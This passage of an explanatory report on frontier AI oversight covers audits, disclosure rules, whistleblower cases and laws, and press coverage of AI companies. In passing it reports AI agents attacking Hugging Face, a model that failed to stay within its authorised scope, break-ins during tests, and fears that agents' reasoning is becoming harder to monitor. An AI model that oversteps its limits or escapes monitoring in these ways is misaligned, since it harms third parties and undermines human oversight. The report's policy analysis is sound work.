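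An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months or longer, with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator could notice when a minor research model became an everyday tool, which an annual audit could miss. But embedded evaluators may come to see things as the developer does, or soften their findings to keep their access. They also can't inform the public if the developer controls what they publish.

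Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of the company's public documents, but the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has met its obligations, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The law also doesn't clearly entitle state officials to the unredacted report.

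The company still chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests this arrangement is a serious weakness. Factories there had to hire their own auditors to measure pollution, and the auditors routinely reported illegal levels as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. Measuring pollution is much simpler than assessing an AI company, but the financial pressure on an auditor is similar.

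### Does disclosure inform the public?

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that compulsory reporting was needed to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect it to fail to inform the public. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that compulsory disclosure rarely works because people don't read the disclosures, often can't understand them, and have too many other documents to read. Yannis Bakos and colleagues (2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households and found that only one or two in every thousand visitors to software retailers' websites opened the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read much. A system card is longer and harder to understand than most licence agreements, and it concerns a risk that one reader can do little about.

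One reply is that disclosure can be made much simpler, for example with a letter grade, but the evidence from restaurant hygiene grades is disputed. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a large letter grade for hygiene. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that hygiene scores rose and fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho, who now advises the Transparency Index, reanalysed the data with colleagues in 2019. They concluded that a salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A grade for AI developers would have an extra problem, since researchers have no agreed way to measure how safe a developer is.

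Disclosure has worked better when someone reads it on the public's behalf. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report the toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reporters looked them up, though few residents would ever do so. James Hamilton (1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about the heaviest polluters and that the companies' share prices fell when the first figures came out. Reported releases fell by almost half over the following decade, though some of that decline may have come from other laws or from new ways of estimating emissions.

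Frontier AI also has such intermediaries, and their work can benefit people who never open a system card. Commentators such as thezvi work through system cards within days of a launch, METR compares models from different companies, and the Midas Project checked a launch against a published framework.

They can do this only with documents they can get. American factories had to publish their emissions plant by plant, so a reporter could name the worst polluter in town. Reporters will not be able to tell from California's first summary of AI incidents which company was responsible for any of them, and the summary may leave out incidents like the Medicare breach. Legislators could change this without exposing methods or weaknesses. They could widen the definition of an incident and require officials to publish the company's name, the date and a short description once any flaw was fixed.

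## Whistleblowers and leaks

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to meet their release dates. The New York Times later reported the exchange, and 20 members of Congress cited it in a letter to OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August.

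The public often depends on insiders for information that companies do not disclose. A whistleblower is an insider who reports a danger or wrongdoing to an authority or to the public.

### Four ways of speaking out

Suppose a safety engineer discovers that nobody is monitoring a powerful internal model overnight. She could report this to an authority, such as a state attorney general or a congressional committee, which may be able to demand the company's logs and question its managers. She risks retaliation if the company identifies her. Sensitive details can stay confidential, but the public may not hear about the problem for months, if ever.

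An employee could also leak the information to a journalist. If she is identified, the company could dismiss or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of an anonymous source unless the source supplies documents. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises Anthropic on the basis of a leaked draft of a federal AI bill, which he says the company had been circulating privately. Having the text let him object to particular provisions, such as one that would make government orders to halt a model's training expire after 45 days.

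An employee who publicly resigns from an AI developer gives up her salary and any unvested shares, and other developers may hesitate to hire her. People can check who she is and where she worked, but if she respects her confidentiality agreement, she can offer opinions and very few facts.

An open letter spreads the risk of speaking out among everyone who signs it. Readers can see how many insiders share a view and how senior they are, though a text that dozens of people can accept tends to be general. AI company employees used open letters for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in 2024 and "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026.

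Some insiders go to both regulators and the press. Frances Haugen left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and The Wall Street Journal. Facebook complained that reporters quoted its research selectively, but it could not dismiss the story as one former employee's opinion.

### Confidentiality agreements and company shares

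A non-disclosure agreement bars an employee from revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticizing the company, even if they reveal no secrets. Frontier developers pay their staff partly in shares, which can be worth several years' salary, so a threat to those shares gives employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later a lead author of *AI 2027*, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned.

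OpenAI's agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent former employee was satisfied with the company or had signed. After Vox reported on the agreements that May, Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause, and OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce it or take back their shares. Kokotajlo had little legal protection, and press coverage made the company change course.

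In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements and to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that trade secrets should stay secret.

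The letter also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but many of the dangers the signatories feared were not illegal. Unlike an accountant who finds faked profits, a researcher who thinks next year's model will be uncontrollable usually can't point to a statute that has been broken.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

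Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares in the company would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which relays an interview he gave to Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain from the success of a company he was criticising.

Five days after the resignation, the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI received in 2024. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of readers was much smaller. Even so, few statements about AI by anyone below the rank of chief executive can have reached so many people.

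Anthropic's leaders did not try to discredit Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, but he did not propose that Anthropic stop building more powerful models.

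Coxon gave outsiders very little to check. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, and that he was worried about the industry's direction. His posts are good evidence of what some people inside the companies believe, especially since Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him. They are much weaker evidence that those people are right about extinction.

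The posts also had less effect on Congress than early reports suggested. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited them with uniting Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar behind a single AI safety bill. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

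### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The security team found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on the app Signal. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later. Constantin identifies the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

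OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it generally kept employment matters private.

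The researchers had published their own account the day before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to preserve that ability, and that he said he had removed sensitive details from the material he shared.

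Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email and told an executive about it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that all three denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor. They worried the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

Critics quickly called this retaliation. "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," said Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, in remarks published by the progressive news site Common Dreams. Koch and two other advocates pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's president had signed the White House's voluntary accord only two days before the dismissals. The accord's commitments included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

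The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Disappearing messages might suggest that the researchers had something to hide, but many people use them for privacy, and once the messages are gone, nobody can use them to clear the researchers. The researchers' claim that they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives would be easier to verify, because those people could confirm or deny it.

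OpenAI's concern about model designs is plausible. When Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's that autumn, it listed model architectures among the few things its employees should not share with METR, because of the high risk of a leak. But a written list also lets employees know in advance what they must not share. The three researchers say they worked within the norms of the time and that nobody has explained in writing what they mishandled.

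In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by warning the board about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over the warnings. More than two years later, outsiders have little evidence beyond the two sides' statements.

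On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They also urged OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models in place until there was independent oversight. OpenAI said on 18 November that the pause had ended on 1 October, four weeks before the letter, which the legislators seem not to have known when they wrote it.

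*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI did. The claim is more accurate for incidents with no outside victim, where an employee may be the only possible source.

### What the law protects

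The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would address the difficulty that the "Right to Warn" letter described. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades. California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold for dangers. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

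| | US bill | California's SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Current and former employees, contractors | Employees who work on serious safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and others |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if substantial and specific | Only if catastrophic (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage) | Generally no |
| Where they can report | Congress, federal authorities, their employer | State attorney general, federal authorities, some people inside the company | Their employer, public authorities, and in some cases the public |

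SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law's own requirements, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU directive is the only one of the three that clearly allows some people to go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. It does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco, where many of the leading developers' staff work. New York dropped whistleblower protection from its frontier AI law, but its general employment law already protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

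Under Grassley's bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. His bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Congress had not finished the defence bill on 1 December. If neither bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have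 to start again.

Even if Grassley's bill passes, it might not protect someone in Korbak's position. His warnings to managers could qualify for protection, but METR and Redwood are private organisations, and neither the bill nor SB 53 lists such groups among those to whom an employee can safely report a concern. Yet METR and Redwood may understand a warning about a model's reasoning better than most officials would.

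Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would clearly have protected an OpenAI employee who warned Services Australia about the Medicare breach in August. The breach was far from catastrophic, and neither text lists foreign agencies among the bodies employees can report to.

Employees also have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, which is difficult when the company offers another reason. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report was a contributing factor, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

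### How far to rely on insiders

Studies of corporate fraud suggest that insiders are worth listening to. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds. Whistleblowers there can receive a share of the money that the government recovers, a reward that Grassley's bill does not offer.

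Many warnings about AI are predictions, whereas fraud breaks a law and usually leaves records. An investigator can check an engineer's report that nobody was monitoring a model. If the engineer says AI will probably kill everyone by 2030, her job gives her better knowledge of today's systems than outsiders have, but no comparable knowledge of how governments, rival companies and future models will behave.

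Insiders can also misread what they see. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He released a transcript of his conversations with it, and most researchers who commented were unconvinced. Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Whistleblower laws generally allow for honest mistakes by requiring a reasonable belief rather than proof and leaving the investigation to the authorities. Lemoine's transcript similarly let other people read the evidence and reject his conclusion.

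People who resign in protest are probably more alarmed than the average employee. But those who stay have salaries and shares that depend on the company's success, so their silence is no better evidence of what employees think. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, run by someone outside the companies, would show how common Coxon's fears are.

The most serious objection is that an insider may release something dangerous, such as a method of attack or a design that helps a careless rival. This is a good reason to prefer reports to an authority that can keep the details confidential, but such reports help only if the authority has staff who understand them and the power to act on them. The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted people to be free to go public only after such channels had failed, and even then without revealing more than necessary.

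Wiblin argues that pressure from insiders, journalists and campaigners has achieved a lot for the modest effort behind it. He attributes this partly to the many people in the companies who want to do the right thing and partly to the companies' fear of losing staff they need. He thinks this pressure is becoming more important because events are moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for governments. But insiders can report only what someone inside has noticed, so no whistleblower could have revealed the Medicare breach while OpenAI did not know about it.

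## News coverage: how the press selects and frames AI development

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The Journal also reported on break-ins during Google's tests. Yet the newspaper's owner, News Corp, earns money from OpenAI through a licensing deal, which the Journal discloses in its articles. Many newsrooms depend on AI companies for information, and some for income, but they are also among the few organisations that can find out what the companies have not announced.

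### Agenda-setting, framing and indexing

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on what people think is important. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named it in 1972, after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues in the 1968 presidential election. The voters ranked the issues in almost exactly the order of how much coverage each received. Editors also cover what readers already care about, so the match could not show whether coverage shaped voters' concerns or followed them. In a 2017 study, Gary King and colleagues tested whether coverage affects public discussion by having small groups of American news outlets publish stories on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, the stories increased Twitter discussion of the policy area by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume.

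News coverage seems to matter most for things people cannot see for themselves, as Harold Zucker argued in 1978. People can judge a new data centre next door without the press, but few Australians could have worried about the Medicare breach until the prime minister announced it.

Framing is the way a story presents an issue, including which facts come first, who is responsible and what the solution might be. Reporters can present a data centre as an investment, a strain on the electricity supply or a way to stay ahead of China, and readers will judge it by different standards in each case. INK (2026), a public relations agency, found that between late 2025 and mid-2026 the focus of data-centre stories shifted from the size of the opportunity to water, the electricity grid and community trust. INK sells advice on publicity, so it benefits when coverage looks difficult, but the strength of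 local opposition makes the shift plausible.

Frames don't always follow party lines. Media Matters, a progressive group that monitors conservative media, found in *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* that some commentators called AI an existential threat while others championed its growth. Even so, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a study of six countries, found that left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets prioritized different AI risks and used different language to describe them. Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider supplied almost a quarter of the study's American articles, so business publications strongly influenced the results.

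Indexing is the habit of limiting the views in a story to those that powerful people are already debating. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed the idea in 1990, using The New York Times' coverage of American policy on Nicaragua. He focused on government officials, who control much of the information on foreign policy. AI companies have similar control over information about AI, so reporters may follow the range of opinion in the industry instead. Campaigners had wanted slower AI development for years, but the idea became much easier to report as a serious option when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for it in September 2026.

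Jeff Jarvis, an American journalism scholar, argues that the media treat the heads of AI companies as experts when they should be investigating those executives' beliefs about humanity's future (as reported in Downes, 2026, *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*). If reporters mostly cover what industry leaders debate among themselves, they will give this argument little space, because the executives have no reason to debate it.

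### Who spoke before ChatGPT

Researchers study coverage through content analysis, recording the same features of every article in a sample, by hand or by computer. The best-known early example for AI, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), covered eight months of reporting in six British outlets. According to the Reuters Institute's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice the share from universities and six times the share from government.

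Brennen and his colleagues concluded that the coverage often repeated companies' self-interested claims and made AI look like a private commercial matter, which left little room for public action. Right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. In a follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), Brennen, Schulz and colleagues found that about 17% of sources were academics.

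Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released. Three-quarters of the articles cited someone from business, one in six cited a politician or official, and only eight cited an activist. They also recorded whether each source had a stake in the product under discussion, as university researchers do when they describe their own systems.

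| Sources in the article | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake, or no sources at all | 12% | 71% |

A reporter who plans a critical article will look for critics, so the sources did not necessarily cause the tone. When an article quoted only people with a stake and was still mainly negative, the criticism came from the journalist. Tone also varied by newspaper, with benefits dominating 58% of the Journal's articles but only 29% of the Post's.

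About a quarter of the articles raised questions of power, regulation and oversight. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied coverage from a similar period in the US, the UK, Germany and Switzerland. Trained coders recorded who put forward each frame in an article. Journalists supplied 63% of the frames, business people 13%, scientists 12% and politicians 3%. Business people therefore supplied about 36% of the frames that did not come from journalists. This is close to the British figure for 2018, although the two studies counted different things. Ethics was the least common of the six main frames.

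The researchers then analysed the coverage with a computer program, which ranked politicians first, at 33%, with journalists at only 15%. The program counted people and organisations that appeared as the subject of a sentence, even if they offered no interpretation, and often missed the journalist who wrote the article. Automated studies can cover far more articles, but this comparison is a good reason to be cautious about their findings on who dominates the debate.

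### Coverage since ChatGPT

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the European Commission and Parliament, examines worldwide mainstream news coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Coverage rose from fewer than 1,000 articles a month in 2022 to about twelve times as many in June 2023. A computer program classed more articles as positive than as neutral or negative, and fewer than 30% as negative. Economics and policy were the most common frames.

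However, many of the positive headlines were about start-ups that had won investment or prizes, and some of the negative ones were about start-ups that had gone bankrupt. Even if the program labelled these stories correctly, they provide little evidence of how the press treats frontier developers. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47% of Danish articles as positive and 21% as negative, but it has the same limitation because its subject was how Danish companies use AI.

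News coverage of AI was much less positive in North America than in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked two language models to state the lesson of each story and judge its tone. In North American outlets, 33% of the AI stories were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other three places. Governments have more control over the press in China and parts of the Middle East, so the lower figures there may not reflect editors' own judgement.

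The researchers also checked 1,000 articles from each region that were not mainly about AI, and 41% of the North American ones were negative. The same outlets were therefore less negative about AI than about other subjects. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary lesson, but the gap shrank to 5 points after the researchers controlled for overall tone. AI stories about politics, law, media and entertainment were the most negative, while those about health care, finance and computer chips were more positive.

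| Study | Period | Outlets | Articles | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | Eight months to 2018 | Six British | 760 | Mixed methods |
| Zai and colleagues | Nov 2020 – Nov 2022 | Eight in four countries | 1,588 | By hand and automated |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 – June 2022 | Three American | 208 | By hand |
| Piper and Pearman | Jan 2022 – Sept 2024 | Twelve in four regions | 8,924 on AI, 4,000 others | Language models |
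| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Jan 2022 – July 2025 | Mainstream online media worldwide | 293,729 | Automated |
| Constructive Institute | 2025 | Danish print media and two broadcasters' websites | 498 | By hand |

The later studies mostly measured tone and topics, so they cannot show whether industry still supplies a third of the sources. They also end before the security incidents of 2026. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that two of the same American newspapers wrote most about AI's effects on society and the economy. When the newspapers covered ethical problems, they assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals.

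A few companies and executives get most of the attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) counted 12,000 articles from 2025 in 37 markets. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%. Sam Altman had 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Elon Musk 27% and Dario Amodei 4%. Carma sells media analysis to companies, and its figures predate 2026, when Anthropic was much more prominent.

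OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted news reports of AI harm into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and found that some were getting a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A theme's share may shrink because editors have lost interest in it, even if the harm is as common as before, so a legislator who follows the news could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away.

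### How reporters cover a launch

Companies often brief selected journalists before an announcement under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, several outlets published articles the same day because their reporters had already seen the model work. An embargo gives reporters time to read the documents and call outside experts. But the company decides which reporters get this extra time, and their articles all come out at once, when public interest is highest and few independent people have used the product.

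Most reporters don't return to an AI product after first covering it. "What is missing is follow-up reporting," the journalism professor Marisa Porto says in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*. It takes months to find out whether people adopted a product and whether it worked, and by then there are newer products to write about. The Atlantic's Charlie Warzel adds that journalists tend to flock to whatever fills their own social media feeds.

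Reporters also depend on companies for access. Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI for a critical profile that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020, and she has said that the company then refused to speak to her for three years. Her later work shows that a reporter can cover a company without official access by interviewing current and former staff, but this takes far longer than attending a briefing.

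Few newsrooms can spare someone for that long. According to the Pew Research Center, American newspapers cut newsroom staff by 57% between 2008 and 2020. AI may make this worse. The Irish Times' *Media's to-do list for 2026 looks more daunting than ever* (2026) reports on a survey of 280 media executives, who expected to lose more than 40% of their search engine traffic by 2029 as chatbots and AI summaries answer questions directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, helps by paying for reporters to work on AI at established outlets. Some of its money comes from donors worried about catastrophic risks, so readers may want to know about that funding too.

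Even a specialist cannot test an unreleased model. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result without a proof, a careful reporter could still describe it as the company's claim, explain what was missing and return to the story later. Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, argues that American outlets often print executives' statements without context or challenge. Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at Oxford, told Straight Arrow News that he had also noticed reporters accepting developers' claims without serious scrutiny.

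Reporters can investigate a company's conduct more easily than its models because they don't need access to the models to do so. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, and The New York Times revealed the 2023 theft from the company's messaging system. Such stories depend on documents and on people willing to talk, so a company's treatment of leakers affects what the public can read.

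### Licensing deals

AI companies pay some publishers for the right to train models on their articles or show them in answers. News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, The Atlantic, The Guardian and The Washington Post have also made agreements with OpenAI. The New York Times has a conflict of interest in the other direction, because it has been suing OpenAI for copyright infringement since December 2023.

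The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) found that news executives saw licensing as a possible source of new revenue. The Irish Times adds that only 20% of them expected this revenue to be significant, and another 20% expected none.

Studies of advertising suggest how such payments might affect coverage. Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz (2006) found that personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend investment funds that had advertised with them, but found no such pattern in The New York Times or The Wall Street Journal. However, Graham Beattie and colleagues (2021) found that American newspapers gave less coverage to safety recalls by carmakers that had advertised more with them.

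A multiyear licensing contract may put less pressure on editors than advertising, which a company can withdraw at short notice, although the publisher will eventually want to renew the contract. The Journal published an unwelcome report on GPT-6.1 Astra despite its owner's deal, but that report can't show whether any newsroom has dropped a story or softened a headline. Because publishers signed at different times, researchers could test for an effect by comparing how each outlet's coverage of OpenAI changed after its deal with how coverage changed over the same months at outlets without one.

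### Too much hype or too little?

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes opposing criticisms of the press. Some critics think reporters help companies sell their products. Others, including many computer scientists, complain that coverage is relentlessly negative and focuses too much on killer robots.

In 2026 some critics argued that frightening stories about AI were a form of hype. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Bode blamed the technology industry for persuading reporters to repeat this. *The New York Times is grasping at straws*, a conservative opinion piece in The Blaze, also called the newspaper's coverage apocalyptic, but blamed the Times's sympathy for Anthropic and the movements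 most worried about AI.

Both critics blur the difference between reporting a fear and endorsing it. Jacob Coxon's claim about what AI developers feared was newsworthy whether or not the developers were right. Bode has a stronger case against any outlet that presented their fear as fact.

Coverage from the year before ChatGPT gives some support to the opposite complaint, that journalists dismiss real progress. Vicsek and colleagues studied articles from three leading American newspapers and found that more than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and that expressions of disappointment were more common than grand promises. The term "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when it did, the articles tended to criticise it. Many of the articles may have been accurate, since products such as IBM's Watson had fallen short. But they gave readers little warning of coming advances such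 as GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training two months after the sample ended.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 that also found more critical coverage than people had assumed. This weakens the claim that the leading newspapers simply repeat hype, though critical articles can still be wrong.

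To settle the argument, researchers would have to measure accuracy as well as tone. They could collect checkable claims about what AI can do, or soon will, from a random sample of articles, then compare them a year or two later with independent tests and records of actual use. If most errors were overestimates, the complaint about hype would be the stronger one. They should score claims about current products separately from forecasts, because both complaints could be right. A reporter may exaggerate what a new assistant can do now and still underestimate what models will do in two years.

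### Where people get their news

Surveys usually ask where people get news in general, which may differ from where they get news about AI. In Pew's 2025 surveys, 53% of American adults said they got news from social media at least sometimes, and 9% said the same of chatbots. Social media lets insiders such as Coxon speak to the public directly, but nobody has to check a post before it spreads.

Several frontier developers also own platforms where people find news. Google runs the leading search engine, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI and X belong to the same corporate group. Porto warned in Straight Arrow News that companies such as Google and Meta can change what appears on their sites, which influences what people talk about. These companies could therefore affect how many people see a story about their own AI without influencing how it is written.

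Chatbots and AI summaries add a further difficulty because they rewrite the news. *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026) cites an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini answered questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Newer models may do better. The paper also cites a small study from January 2026, in which habitual users saw chatbots as politically neutral and kept trusting them despite frequent factual errors.

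Someone who asks ChatGPT about the attack on Hugging Face gets an answer from a product of OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack. The answer may be fair, but outsiders would find it harder to notice a pattern of omissions in a chatbot's answers than in a newspaper's coverage. A newspaper with a financial interest in OpenAI can disclose that interest beside the article, and readers can compare its account with a competitor's. A chatbot user sees one answer, which may differ from the answer the next person gets.

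## Public inquiry: how earlier technologies were examined

A public inquiry is an official examination that takes evidence, at least partly in public, and reports its findings. Some inquiries can order a company to hand over its records, which a journalist cannot do. The Institute for Government's *Public inquiries* cites Jason Beer, Britain's leading authority on the subject, who says that an inquiry asks what happened, why it happened and who is to blame, and how to prevent it from happening again.

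A consultation collects opinions and does not try to establish facts. An expert committee answers technical questions for a minister, often in private. Police and regulators investigate whether someone has broken particular rules, which can lead to a prosecution or a fine. A British inquiry may criticise people but cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

### What an inquiry can do

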